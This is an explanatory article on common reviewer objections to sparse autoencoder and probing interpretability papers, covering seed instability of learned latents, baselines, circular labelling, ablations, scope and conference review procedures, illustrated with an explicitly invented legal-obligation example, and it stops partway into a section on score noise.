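# Peer-review objections to sparse autoencoder and probing papers: random seeds, baselines, ablations, circular labels and scope

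## What these papers claim and how they are reviewed

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network has learned by examining the numbers inside it. Two common tools are the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks those numbers into parts, and the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one chosen property from them. A typical paper applies one or both to a language model and reports that the model represents a property, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement.

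Sparse autoencoder and probing papers keep drawing the same objections: the authors trained only once, compared their method with no baseline or an unfair one, removed part of the model in a way that could not support their conclusion, tested a label on the examples it came from, or claimed more than they had tested. Peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a conference accepts it, is one of the places where authors have to answer these objections.

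### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own vector of activations, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long.

Interpreting neurons one at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that one neuron in a small language model was active in academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more properties than its vectors have dimensions, as long as each property appears only rarely. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) still call this a hypothesis in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but it led researchers to look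 for a method that can find more directions than a vector has dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a method. It takes an activation vector $x$ of length $n$, turns it into a longer vector $z$ of length $m$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder and the right-hand one is the decoder. The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, and most latents should be zero for any given token. The function $\sigma$ helps make them zero. In the basic design, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies ReLU before TopK so that no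 negative value remains. It also tries JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero.

Training a ReLU autoencoder means making this quantity small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by $\lambda$. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that ReLU alone leaves many small positive values. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input without separating anything. Reconstruction suffers if $\lambda$ is too high, but too many latents stay active to be readable if it is too low. TopK fixes the number of active latents, so it doesn't need the second term. The basic equations have changed little since then. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*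 (2026) begins its method with the same encoder, decoder and two loss terms.

Writing the decoder out as a sum makes it easier to see what the SAE has learned:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_m v_m$$

Each $v_i$ is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and represents a direction in activation space. The set of these directions is the *dictionary*. For each token, the SAE reconstructs the activation from a few dictionary entries, each multiplied by the value of its latent.

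A *feature* is the property of the input that a latent or a direction is supposed to represent. Many papers use "feature" and "latent" interchangeably, and Sharkey and colleagues note that some researchers switched to "latent" because "feature" had come to mean several different things. The distinction matters because SAEs are trained for accurate and sparse reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a given latent follows a property a person would recognise. *Position* (2025), an essay on what SAEs are good for, requires an interpretable latent's values to correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

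The language model stays frozen while the SAE trains, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. The dictionary is therefore a description fitted to an already trained model, and anyone with the same activations can fit another.

### Linear probes

With an SAE, researchers get the parts first and ask what they mean later. A probe starts from the other end. The researcher chooses a property, collects texts with and without it, runs them through the frozen model and saves the activations. A linear probe then learns one weight per number in the vector:

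$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the text has the property. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on some of the texts and measures accuracy on the others. The vector $w$ is again a direction in activation space, so papers often compare probes with latents.

High probe accuracy means that a simple classifier can recover the property from the activations at that layer, but it doesn't show that later layers use the property. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem that probes find correlations rather than causes.

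### An invented paper, from training run to title

Suppose a team wants to show that a language model represents legal obligation, which distinguishes "the tenant shall pay" from "the tenant may pay". The example and its numbers are invented, but the team follows the usual steps. It breaks the model's activations into parts, describes one part, and tests the description.

The team takes a model with 24 layers, saves activations from layer 12, and trains one SAE with 16,384 latents. Before training, the computer fills the weight matrices with random numbers and shuffles the data. The *seed* is the number that fixes those choices. Rerunning the same code with the same seed should give (nearly) the same SAE, while another seed starts training from different weights. The team trains only with seed 0. Reviewers object to a single training run because nobody knows whether seed 1 would have produced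 a latent for obligation at all. Evaluation can have seeds too. A different random draw of test clauses may move a score by a point or two, so an improvement of that size may be due to the draw.

The team next looks for the right latent by collecting 1,000 contract clauses, half of which impose a duty, and checking how well each latent separates those from the rest. Latent 7,041 does best, putting 91 percent of clauses on the correct side. Whether that is a good score depends on the *baseline*, the score that another method gets on the same task. Searching for the word "shall" might do nearly as well, as might a linear probe on layer 12.

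A *matched baseline* uses the same layer, clauses and amount of searching as the team's method, but omits the component credited with the result, here the learned dictionary. One such baseline is a *random control*, which runs the same search over 16,384 random directions. The best of so many candidates will score fairly well by chance, and the control measures how well. The team reports none of these comparisons.

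The standard way to name a latent, which Shu and colleagues call MaxAct, is to collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they share. The team gives its top twenty passages to a language model, which returns the description "legal obligations". A language model then uses that description to predict where the latent is active in some passages, and the description is scored by how well the predictions match the real activations. The whole procedure is called *automated interpretation*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early paper to use it, with model credits from OpenAI. In the invented paper, the scoring passages come from the same top twenty, which are all contracts, so "text from contracts" or "the word *shall*" would have scored just as well. The evaluation is circular because it tests the description on the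 same evidence that produced it.

So far the team has shown at most that layer 12 contains information about obligation. To show that the model uses this information, the team performs an *ablation*, which means removing the latent's contribution and observing the effect on the output.

$$x' = x - z_{7041}\,v_{7041}$$

The remaining layers run on $x'$ instead of $x$. Asked whether a clause binds the tenant, the model now gets 71 percent right, down from 84. But the team has not removed anything else of the same size for comparison, so the drop could come from damage in general. The details of the removal matter as well. Had the team swapped in the SAE's whole reconstruction with one latent set to zero, it would also have thrown away everything the SAE failed to rebuild. (Authors use "ablation" in a second sense, for leaving out a part of their own method to see whether that part earns its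 place. A reviewer who asks for "an ablation" may mean either.)

The invented paper is titled "Language Models Use a Concept of Legal Obligation", but it studies only one model. Its evidence for "use" is one ablation at one layer, and its evidence for "a concept of legal obligation" comes from English contracts in which the duties are mostly expressed with the same verb. Titles like this one prompt objections to *scope*, meaning the models, layers, data and kinds of conclusion that a claim is meant to cover. These objections would apply even if every experiment were flawless.

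### Review at a machine-learning conference

Conference papers carry unusual weight in computer science compared with journal articles. The main venues for work like the invented paper are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

Authors meet some of these objections on the submission forms, before review. In its 2024 guidelines, ICML asked authors whether they had reported error bars, for instance across random seeds. In *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist*, NeurIPS asks whether the claims in the abstract match how far the results can be expected to generalize. Answering "no" does not necessarily lead to rejection. NeurIPS, in its 2022 checklist, accepted the amount of computation required as a reason for omitting error bars, and an author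 who has trained one large SAE on one large model can use that reason.

Review works much the same way at each venue. At ICLR, three to five reviewers usually read each paper (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*). Reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. Each reviewer writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, and scores the paper overall and on qualities such as soundness and presentation. For 2026, ICLR's overall ratings ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two, while NeurIPS and ICML used 1 to 6. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) describes papers rated 3 (borderline reject) and 4 (borderline accept) as both technically solid, and gives limited evaluation as an example of what counts against them. A sound experiment with a missing baseline could therefore receive either rating.

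None of these objections is unique to interpretability. ICLR's guide for 2026 reviewers reprints an example review that recommends rejecting a reinforcement learning paper. The reviewer asks why there are so few runs, suspects that the authors did not tune the competing method properly, and calls one sentence in the paper an "over-claim not supported by the results".

Authors then answer the reviews in a *rebuttal* before the decision. Venues have different rules for what it can include. For ICLR 2027, reviews appear on 29 October 2026, and authors have until 11 November to post replies and upload a revised paper, in which software marks the changes. Reviewers may ignore a revision that differs too much from the original. NeurIPS doesn't allow a revised paper at this stage, but authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and include new results. ICML held its 2026 discussion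 in three rounds of at most 5,000 characters each.

A good answer from the team with the legal latent depends on these rules. The team may be able to train four more SAEs on a small model in two weeks, and at ICLR it could add the results to the paper. It probably would not have time to repeat everything on a second, larger model, and ICLR tells reviewers that the new experiments they request should be limited in scope. NeurIPS also reminds reviewers that authors may lack the computers to run a large experiment at short notice.

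An *area chair*, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the rebuttal, leads the reviewers' discussion and writes a meta-review with a recommendation. A NeurIPS area chair can go against unanimous reviewers if they write a justification as thorough as a full review, and they go through the decisions with a senior area chair before those become final. In 2026 NeurIPS also began a trial in which area chairs write a first meta-review before the rebuttal (NeurIPS, *Refining the Review Cycle*, 2026). This first meta-review should tell authors which points could change the outcome, and the handbook gives a missing critical baseline as one example. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4 percent.

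Public access to reviews depends on the venue. ICLR publishes the reviews, replies and decision for every paper that goes through review, including rejected ones. NeurIPS and ICML publish them for accepted papers, but for rejected papers only if the authors agree. Their public reviews therefore over-represent accepted papers, and anyone who wants to see which objections led to rejection has to rely mostly on ICLR.

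ICLR's 2026 review records need careful interpretation. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussion, restored every score to its pre-rebuttal value and assigned new area chairs, who had to judge how the discussion would have ended.

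Some of the most influential work never went through conference review. Anthropic, an AI company, published the study by Bricken and colleagues in October 2023 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for its interpretability research. A summary appeared on Anthropic's site, and the text also circulated on a forum. Such work has no ratings, area chair or rebuttal. Criticism of it appears in comments, forum posts and later papers, often months afterwards, and the authors don't have to answer.

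## Features that change when the autoencoder is retrained

The invented paper bases its case on latent 7,041 from a single SAE, trained with seed 0. Suppose the researchers train a second SAE on the same activations with seed 1. It may reconstruct those activations just as well but have no latent that separates clauses imposing a duty from other clauses. In that case, latent 7,041 exists partly because of the random starting weights, and the researchers can't conclude that the language model has a unit for legal obligation.

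In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights and measured how many latents they shared. In the largest pair, trained on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents each, only 30 percent of the latents had a close counterpart. This percentage depends heavily on what counts as a counterpart.

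### Pairing up the latents

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Latent 7,041 in the second SAE has no more to do with latent 7,041 in the first than any other latent does, and even an exact copy of an SAE would look different, number by number, if someone shuffled its latents. Paulo and Belrose therefore pair the latents up before comparing them:

1. Take each decoder direction $v_i$ in the first SAE and each direction $v'_j$ in the second, and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:
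$$\cos(v_i, v'_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v'_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert\,\lVert v'_j \rVert}$$
2. Give every latent in the first SAE its own partner in the second, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that makes the total similarity $\sum_i \cos(v_i, v'_{\pi(i)})$ as large as possible. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying them all.
3. Do the same with the encoder's weights for each latent, which determine when it becomes active.
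4. Call a latent shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7.

The 0.7 cutoff comes from an earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the research group to which both authors belong. It excludes over 99 percent of the latents whose encoder and decoder pairings disagree. It also excludes quite a few whose pairings agree, because the average similarity in that group was only 0.72. Two "shared" latents can still differ noticeably, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

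Running the Hungarian algorithm on SAEs with 131,000 latents took EleutherAI eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. A measure that needs less computation matches each latent in the first SAE to the most similar latent in the second, then averages those similarity scores. Several latents can be matched to the same one, which can make the two dictionaries look more alike than they are.

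In an invented example, dictionaries A and B have two latents each. A's two latents have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with B's first latent, but only 0.1 and 0.2 with B's second. The average maximum cosine is 0.85 from A to B, but 0.55 from B to A, because B's second latent has no close match in A. One-to-one pairing also gives 0.55, in either direction. If a paper reports only the 0.85, readers can't tell that half of B's latents are missing from A.

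For SAEs of the same size and type, the shortcut seems to do little harm. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same fraction of shared latents with either method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used the shortcut throughout and checked it against Hungarian matching. The two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98 percent. There is more reason to doubt the shortcut when the dictionaries differ in size or when one contains many near-duplicates.

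### What two random dictionaries would score

A similarity score also needs a chance level. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. But each latent gets to pick the best of $m$ candidates, and the largest of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying the two gives the best match that a latent can expect by luck:

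$$c_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

The similarity expected by chance is about 0.08 for 131,072 latents in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, and about 0.33 for 1,024 latents in a small model with 128 dimensions. An average similarity of 0.3 would therefore be nearly four times chance in Llama but no better than chance in the small model.

The formula gives slightly high values for small dictionaries. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* uses extreme value statistics to derive a more exact version, whose predictions came within 0.03 percent of the values for simulated random dictionaries. In a 128-dimensional model, Liu's SAEs reached an average maximum similarity of 0.73. This was 2.44 times the random level, so the random level was about 0.30.

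Chance is mainly a problem for papers that report average similarity, because hardly any random pair would pass the 0.7 cutoff. Even in 128 dimensions, that cutoff is almost eight standard deviations from zero. Random directions are also a lenient baseline, because a model's activations don't spread evenly in all directions. Two SAEs can resemble each other a little just because both follow the overall shape of the data. In EleutherAI's experiment on Pythia 160M, a small language model with 768 dimensions, the latents whose encoder and decoder pairings disagreed had an average similarity of 0.33, compared with the 0.16 the formula gives for random directions.

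### Paulo and Belrose's experiments

Most of Paulo and Belrose's tests used SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M. The SAEs were all trained on the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. Two such SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. With seven more seeds, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one of the nine SAEs. This share seemed to be levelling off above zero as seeds were added, so some latents might have no counterpart however many SAEs one trains.

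EleutherAI's blog post had reported 53 percent for what looks like the same set-up, and adding a third SAE there reduced the unshared fraction to 35 percent. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The exact percentages probably deserve less weight than the trends.

SAEs with larger dictionaries tend to overlap less, which counts against the idea that a big enough SAE will eventually find all of a model's features. Overlap also falls when more latents are active at once, and it rises with longer training. Latents that are active very often tend to have counterparts in all nine SAEs, and the rarest tend to have none, but the relationship between these extremes is not simple.

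On GPT-2, SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90 percent of latents in both seeds, but they used smaller dictionaries. A team therefore can't rely on a stability figure from a paper that used a different type of SAE or a much smaller one.

Unshared latents are harder to interpret on average. Paulo and Belrose used automated interpretation to describe latents, then scored each description on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't. Latents found with more seeds scored higher, but many that appeared in a single SAE also scored well. One of these was active on "definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", and its description scored 0.91. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.27 to it and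 seemed to respond to punctuation. Paulo and Belrose chose such pairs for their contrast, so they aren't typical, but they show that a latent can have a good description and still not reappear after retraining. The invented team's latent for obligation could easily be of this kind.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) appeared online in January 2025, a year before its publication at ICLR. The figures of 30, 42 and 35 percent are the same in both versions, as are the abstract's conclusions. The first version used "feature" and "latent" more or less interchangeably and called unmatched ones "orphans". The ICLR version reserves "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent and drops a sentence suggesting that close to 60 percent of learned features could depend on the seed. It gives the matching procedure in equations, adds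 a second way of scoring descriptions, and links to the trained SAEs. It also offers a partial explanation for the instability of TopK. SAE training has many local optima, and TopK may make this worse because a tiny change in the input can abruptly switch a latent on or off. These changes mostly make the paper more precise, and its case against a single "true" dictionary rests on the same experiments.

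### A more optimistic measurement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They also pair latents with the Hungarian algorithm, but then average the similarities of all the pairs, ignoring sign, to get the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia 160M.

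The 0.80 is an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent is the share of latents that pass a strict test, so the two can't be compared directly. A dictionary could score 0.80 with a sizeable minority of poor matches. Still, the difference seems real, because about 83 percent of the matched latents in one pair of Song and colleagues' SAEs had a cosine above 0.58. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, from a different part of the model, and for each type of SAE they kept whichever of several training settings gave the highest PW-MCC. A team that tunes for consistency can therefore reach 0.80, but one that tunes only for reconstruction may not.

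Similarity also varies widely around the average. Latents active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most frequently active had a mean of 0.96. A claim about a common grammatical pattern is thus much safer than one about a rare concept. Song and colleagues also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the descriptions of two matched latents were. The closest pairs averaged 8.28 and the most distant averaged 1.71.

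Song and colleagues support their optimism with a theorem about two dictionaries that can each reproduce the same data exactly with $k$ active latents. If the data are rich enough, and no two different combinations of $k$ latents within a dictionary give the same vector, the two dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. In an artificial data set with 16 known features, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly (a similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE).

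To count as "rich enough" for the theorem, the data must include a particular set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of latents. The toy problem would need 940,800 examples, and the experiment used 50,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the toy result doesn't contradict the theorem. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that result, and it has very little bearing on an SAE with thousands of latents.

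The authors softened this argument between versions. The 2025 version, titled as a *Position* paper, held that TopK training directly optimises for the theorem's conditions. The 2026 version acknowledges that nobody can check the condition on the data in a real language model, and treats a high PW-MCC as evidence only of approximate consistency. It also corrects the earlier version's attribution of the 30 percent overlap to standard SAEs. Paulo and Belrose had measured that overlap on TopK SAEs and found standard SAEs more stable.

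The two groups still disagree about which type is more stable. In Song and colleagues' tests on Pythia, TopK was more stable than standard ReLU. Many latents in their ReLU dictionaries were rarely active and matched poorly, which lowered the average. This may explain some of the disagreement, but nobody seems to have checked by running both measures on the same SAEs.

### Stable latents and reproducible subspaces

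Training with two or three seeds gives an average stability for a dictionary but reveals little about any one latent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent in one SAE reappears in the other 95. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. The average latent reappeared in about three-quarters of the other SAEs.

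The balance depends on the type of SAE. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
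| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU is the most stable here and reconstructs the activations least well. But better reconstruction doesn't always mean less stability. JumpReLU with 93 active latents matches the best TopK reconstruction score and has a third as many unstable latents. (HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity.)

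The unstable latents matter less. They are active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. To compensate for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still had a smaller effect on both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents also tend to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

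A control experiment repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights to test whether stability reflects anything the model has learned. The fraction of stable latents fell sharply, but many descriptions of the latents still scored well. Checking for recurrence across seeds therefore revealed a failure that automated interpretation would have missed.

Gerasimov and colleagues then looked at the unstable latents as a group. Their individual directions change from seed to seed, but together they span much the same region of activation space in each SAE, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same flat sheet of paper. The researchers built an artificial example with 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

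So a latent that vanishes when the autoencoder is retrained may have been one of many ways to divide up something real. The paper claims only that this mechanism can produce instability, not that it explains every unstable latent in a language model. The shared region is also large. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the latents use, was 59 to 65 percent of the whole space, or about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2.

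### Good reconstruction arrives first

Teams usually stop training when the reconstruction error stops falling. Liu's results suggest that this is too early if individual latents matter. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The decoders from different seeds were then no more alike than random dictionaries. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs before approaching 0.73.

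Liu found the same kind of delay in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. On the largest model, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level when trained for long enough. Stopping training too soon may therefore cause some of the instability that other studies attribute to large dictionaries, but probably not all of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 to 10 billion tokens, the unstable fraction levelled off at around 8 percent.

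High similarity early in training doesn't always last. Many teams restart latents that have stopped activating. In Liu's experiment, restarts raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have overstated the consistency of the final SAEs.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the number of passes. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction on the language model Gemma-2-2B was already close to the reference. Matching the latents gave a different picture:

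| SAE type | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on a partner | Also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A paper could report 67 percent or 2 percent for the same pair of SAEs, depending on whether it applies the cutoff, so readers need to know which rule produced a stability figure.

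These numbers reflect a change in the amount of training data, not in the seed, and the SAEs may well have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and two of them have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights had been different. Starting from the same weights tends to make dictionaries more similar. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, began from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers. Two SAEs from one public collection may therefore not be independent runs.

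### How well the authors' answers work

The obvious reply is to train more seeds, which is often feasible during a rebuttal if the model is small. The invented team could train four more SAEs and look for latent 7,041 in each. An unstable latent, which reappears at most one time in twenty, would almost never turn up in all four. Four matches would therefore rule out a fluke of seed 0, which is what a reviewer most needs to know. They wouldn't prove that the latent is stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' sense, because a latent that reappears three-quarters of the time would also match in all four SAEs in nearly a third of cases.

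The team should also repeat its search from scratch in each new SAE. Matching the old direction tests whether the same latent returns, while a fresh search tests whether any latent separates the clauses about as well, even if its direction is different. If only the fresh search succeeds, the team can still say that SAEs on this layer reliably find a latent for obligation, but it has to stop treating the direction of latent 7,041 as special.

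Another reply is to report only the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues took this further by pooling latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief retraining, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. However, this filter favours common features. Song and colleagues warn that features tied to minority groups or to languages with little text may be less consistent, so the filter could remove the features a study set out to examine. Recurrence also doesn't establish what a latent represents, since a latent for the word "shall" might return in every run without representing obligation.

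Changing the training can also make more latents recur. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the fraction of latents shared between seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. This fraction counts only active latents, and the penalty left about 90 percent of all latents inactive. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained active, so the number of shared latents rose from at most 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller proportional increase than in the percentage.

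Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with around 1,500 latents to check. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether the penalty itself makes latents more reproducible or only helps by shrinking the dictionary. The remaining latents were better for steering, where researchers add a latent's direction to the activations to change the model's output. Among latents with a usable description, the success rate rose from 6.3 to 13 percent. That may be reason enough to use the penalty, even without knowing what causes the stability.

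If a latent doesn't recur, researchers may instead make a claim about a subspace. This works when the subspace is small and they have tested it directly, for instance by showing that the same three or four dimensions carry information about obligation in every run. It works badly as a general defense. The region that Gerasimov and colleagues found takes up about 60 percent of GPT-2's activation space, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 percent of the squared length of a typical random direction. Claiming that obligation lies somewhere inside that region therefore tells readers very little. Results for subspaces need to be compared with a chance level, as do results for single latents.

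A cheaper response is to change the wording. Paulo and Belrose themselves recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, without assuming that it lists the features the model "truly" uses. For exploratory work this is a perfectly good answer, and it costs a sentence. But the rest of the paper has to live with it. A team that accepts it can't go on to count a model's features, or conclude that the model lacks a concept because its SAE has no latent for it. With a third of latents appearing in only one of nine SAEs, an absence from one dictionary is very weak evidence. That is a problem for safety work in particular, where researchers have hoped to search a complete list of features for signs of lying. (Whether any dictionary could be "canonical" is a larger dispute about scope.)

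The most convincing reply, when available, is to show that the causal result doesn't depend on which dictionary was used. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) designed a study in *PHYSSAE* that allows this test. They examine physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation. For each network, they train three SAEs with different seeds and look for latents that follow physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave. They calculate those quantities from a separate reference solution, not from the network's own output. They then subtract a latent's contribution from the network's hidden state, as in the invented team's ablation, but multiply it by a factor that sets the strength of the intervention.

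The paper describes this as bypassing the decoder. The intervention avoids the SAE's reconstruction error, but it still depends on the dictionary because the direction it subtracts is a column of the decoder. Comparing the intervention across the three seeds would show how much. If the best latent for the shock wave in each SAE changes the solution in the same place and by a similar amount, the causal claim holds, even if the three directions have cosine similarities below 0.7.

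Patil and colleagues also apply the same intervention to components from principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two older methods that split activations into directions. The effects of the SAE latents were 1.2 to 4.2 times more concentrated in space than those of the components. This result supports using SAEs over the older methods, but agreement between seeds would be evidence for a separate claim, that the choice of SAE makes no difference.

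The invented team could do the equivalent by finding the best latent for obligation in each of five SAEs, ablating that latent, and reporting all five drops in accuracy. If the original drop was 13 points and the others were 12, 14, 11 and 13, few reviewers would care whether the five latents match, but if the others were 2, 0, 5 and 1, the original result would look like luck.

### Seeds of the autoencoder and seeds of the model

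All of these SAE retraining experiments on language models keep the language model fixed. They show how far a description of one trained model depends on the SAE, but not whether another model, trained in the same way from different starting weights, would represent the same thing. Varying the SAE's seed is enough for a paper about GPT-2 as released, but the claim that "transformers learn a feature for obligation" also requires retraining the language model with different seeds.

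Patil and colleagues train three networks for each of six families of equations and three SAEs for each network, for a total of 54 SAEs. Each family has nine SAEs but only three independent networks, so a claim about what such networks learn rests on three cases. The results also need to be separated by network, because a single average over all nine SAEs would hide whether the variation comes from the SAEs or the networks. If results differ between SAEs trained on the same network, the dictionary is unreliable. If they agree within each network but differ between networks, the networks have learned different things.

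The matching procedure doesn't work across separately trained models, because it relies on cosine similarity and the same dimension needn't mean the same thing in both models. Authors have to compare latents by their activations on the same inputs, or against an outside standard. Patil and colleagues can use the physical quantities as that standard, and the legal team could use its labelled clauses.

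Studies that change the SAE's seed usually don't change the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues all kept that order fixed and changed only the starting weights. A team that tried to reproduce an SAE from its published description would probably also shuffle the data differently, and might find less agreement than these studies did.

Some claims can be tested without training a second SAE. If the team says that subtracting a particular direction lowers GPT-2's accuracy on contract clauses, anyone can test that direction, and it hardly matters whether it came from an SAE, a probe or a guess. A description of latent 7,041 in a published SAE can also be tested without retraining, because others will download and use that same SAE. A linear probe of the kind described earlier barely depends on its starting weights, because its training problem has no separate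 local optima, but the choice of texts still affects it.

A paper needs more seeds when its evidence is the dictionary itself. Examples are claims that a model has a certain number of features for something, that it has none, or that one latent is a natural unit of the model's computation. Comparisons between two types of SAE also need more seeds, because a single run of each can't show whether one method is better or just had a luckier initialization. Song and colleagues recommend routinely reporting consistency in such work, and say that two or three runs are usually enough for a stable average. For a one-off application, they accept that longer training may be a better use of compute, provided the paper lists the missing check as a limitation.

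## Score differences smaller than the noise

Suppose the invented team next proposes a new way of training SAEs. It trains one SAE with the ordinary method and one with the new, then searches each for the latent that best separates clauses imposing a duty from other clauses. The best latent classifies 91 percent of clauses correctly in the ordinary SAE and 93 percent in the new one, and the team reports a gain of two percentage points. A reviewer will object that two SAEs trained with the same method might also differ by that much.

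Such a score can change even when the method doesn't. Retraining produces a different dictionary, and so a different best latent. A new sample of 1,000 clauses contains different hard cases. If a language model describes the latents or judges the descriptions, a new prompt or judge can change the score. If the evaluation includes a probe, refitting it on other texts gives a slightly different classifier. Researchers measure each effect by repeating that step and holding the rest fixed, so the resulting standard deviation covers only that step.

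### How large a gap has to be

Let $S$ be the number of runs per method and $s$ the standard deviation between runs of the same method. At the 95 percent level, the average scores of two methods must differ by at least

$$\Delta^* = t\, s\, \sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

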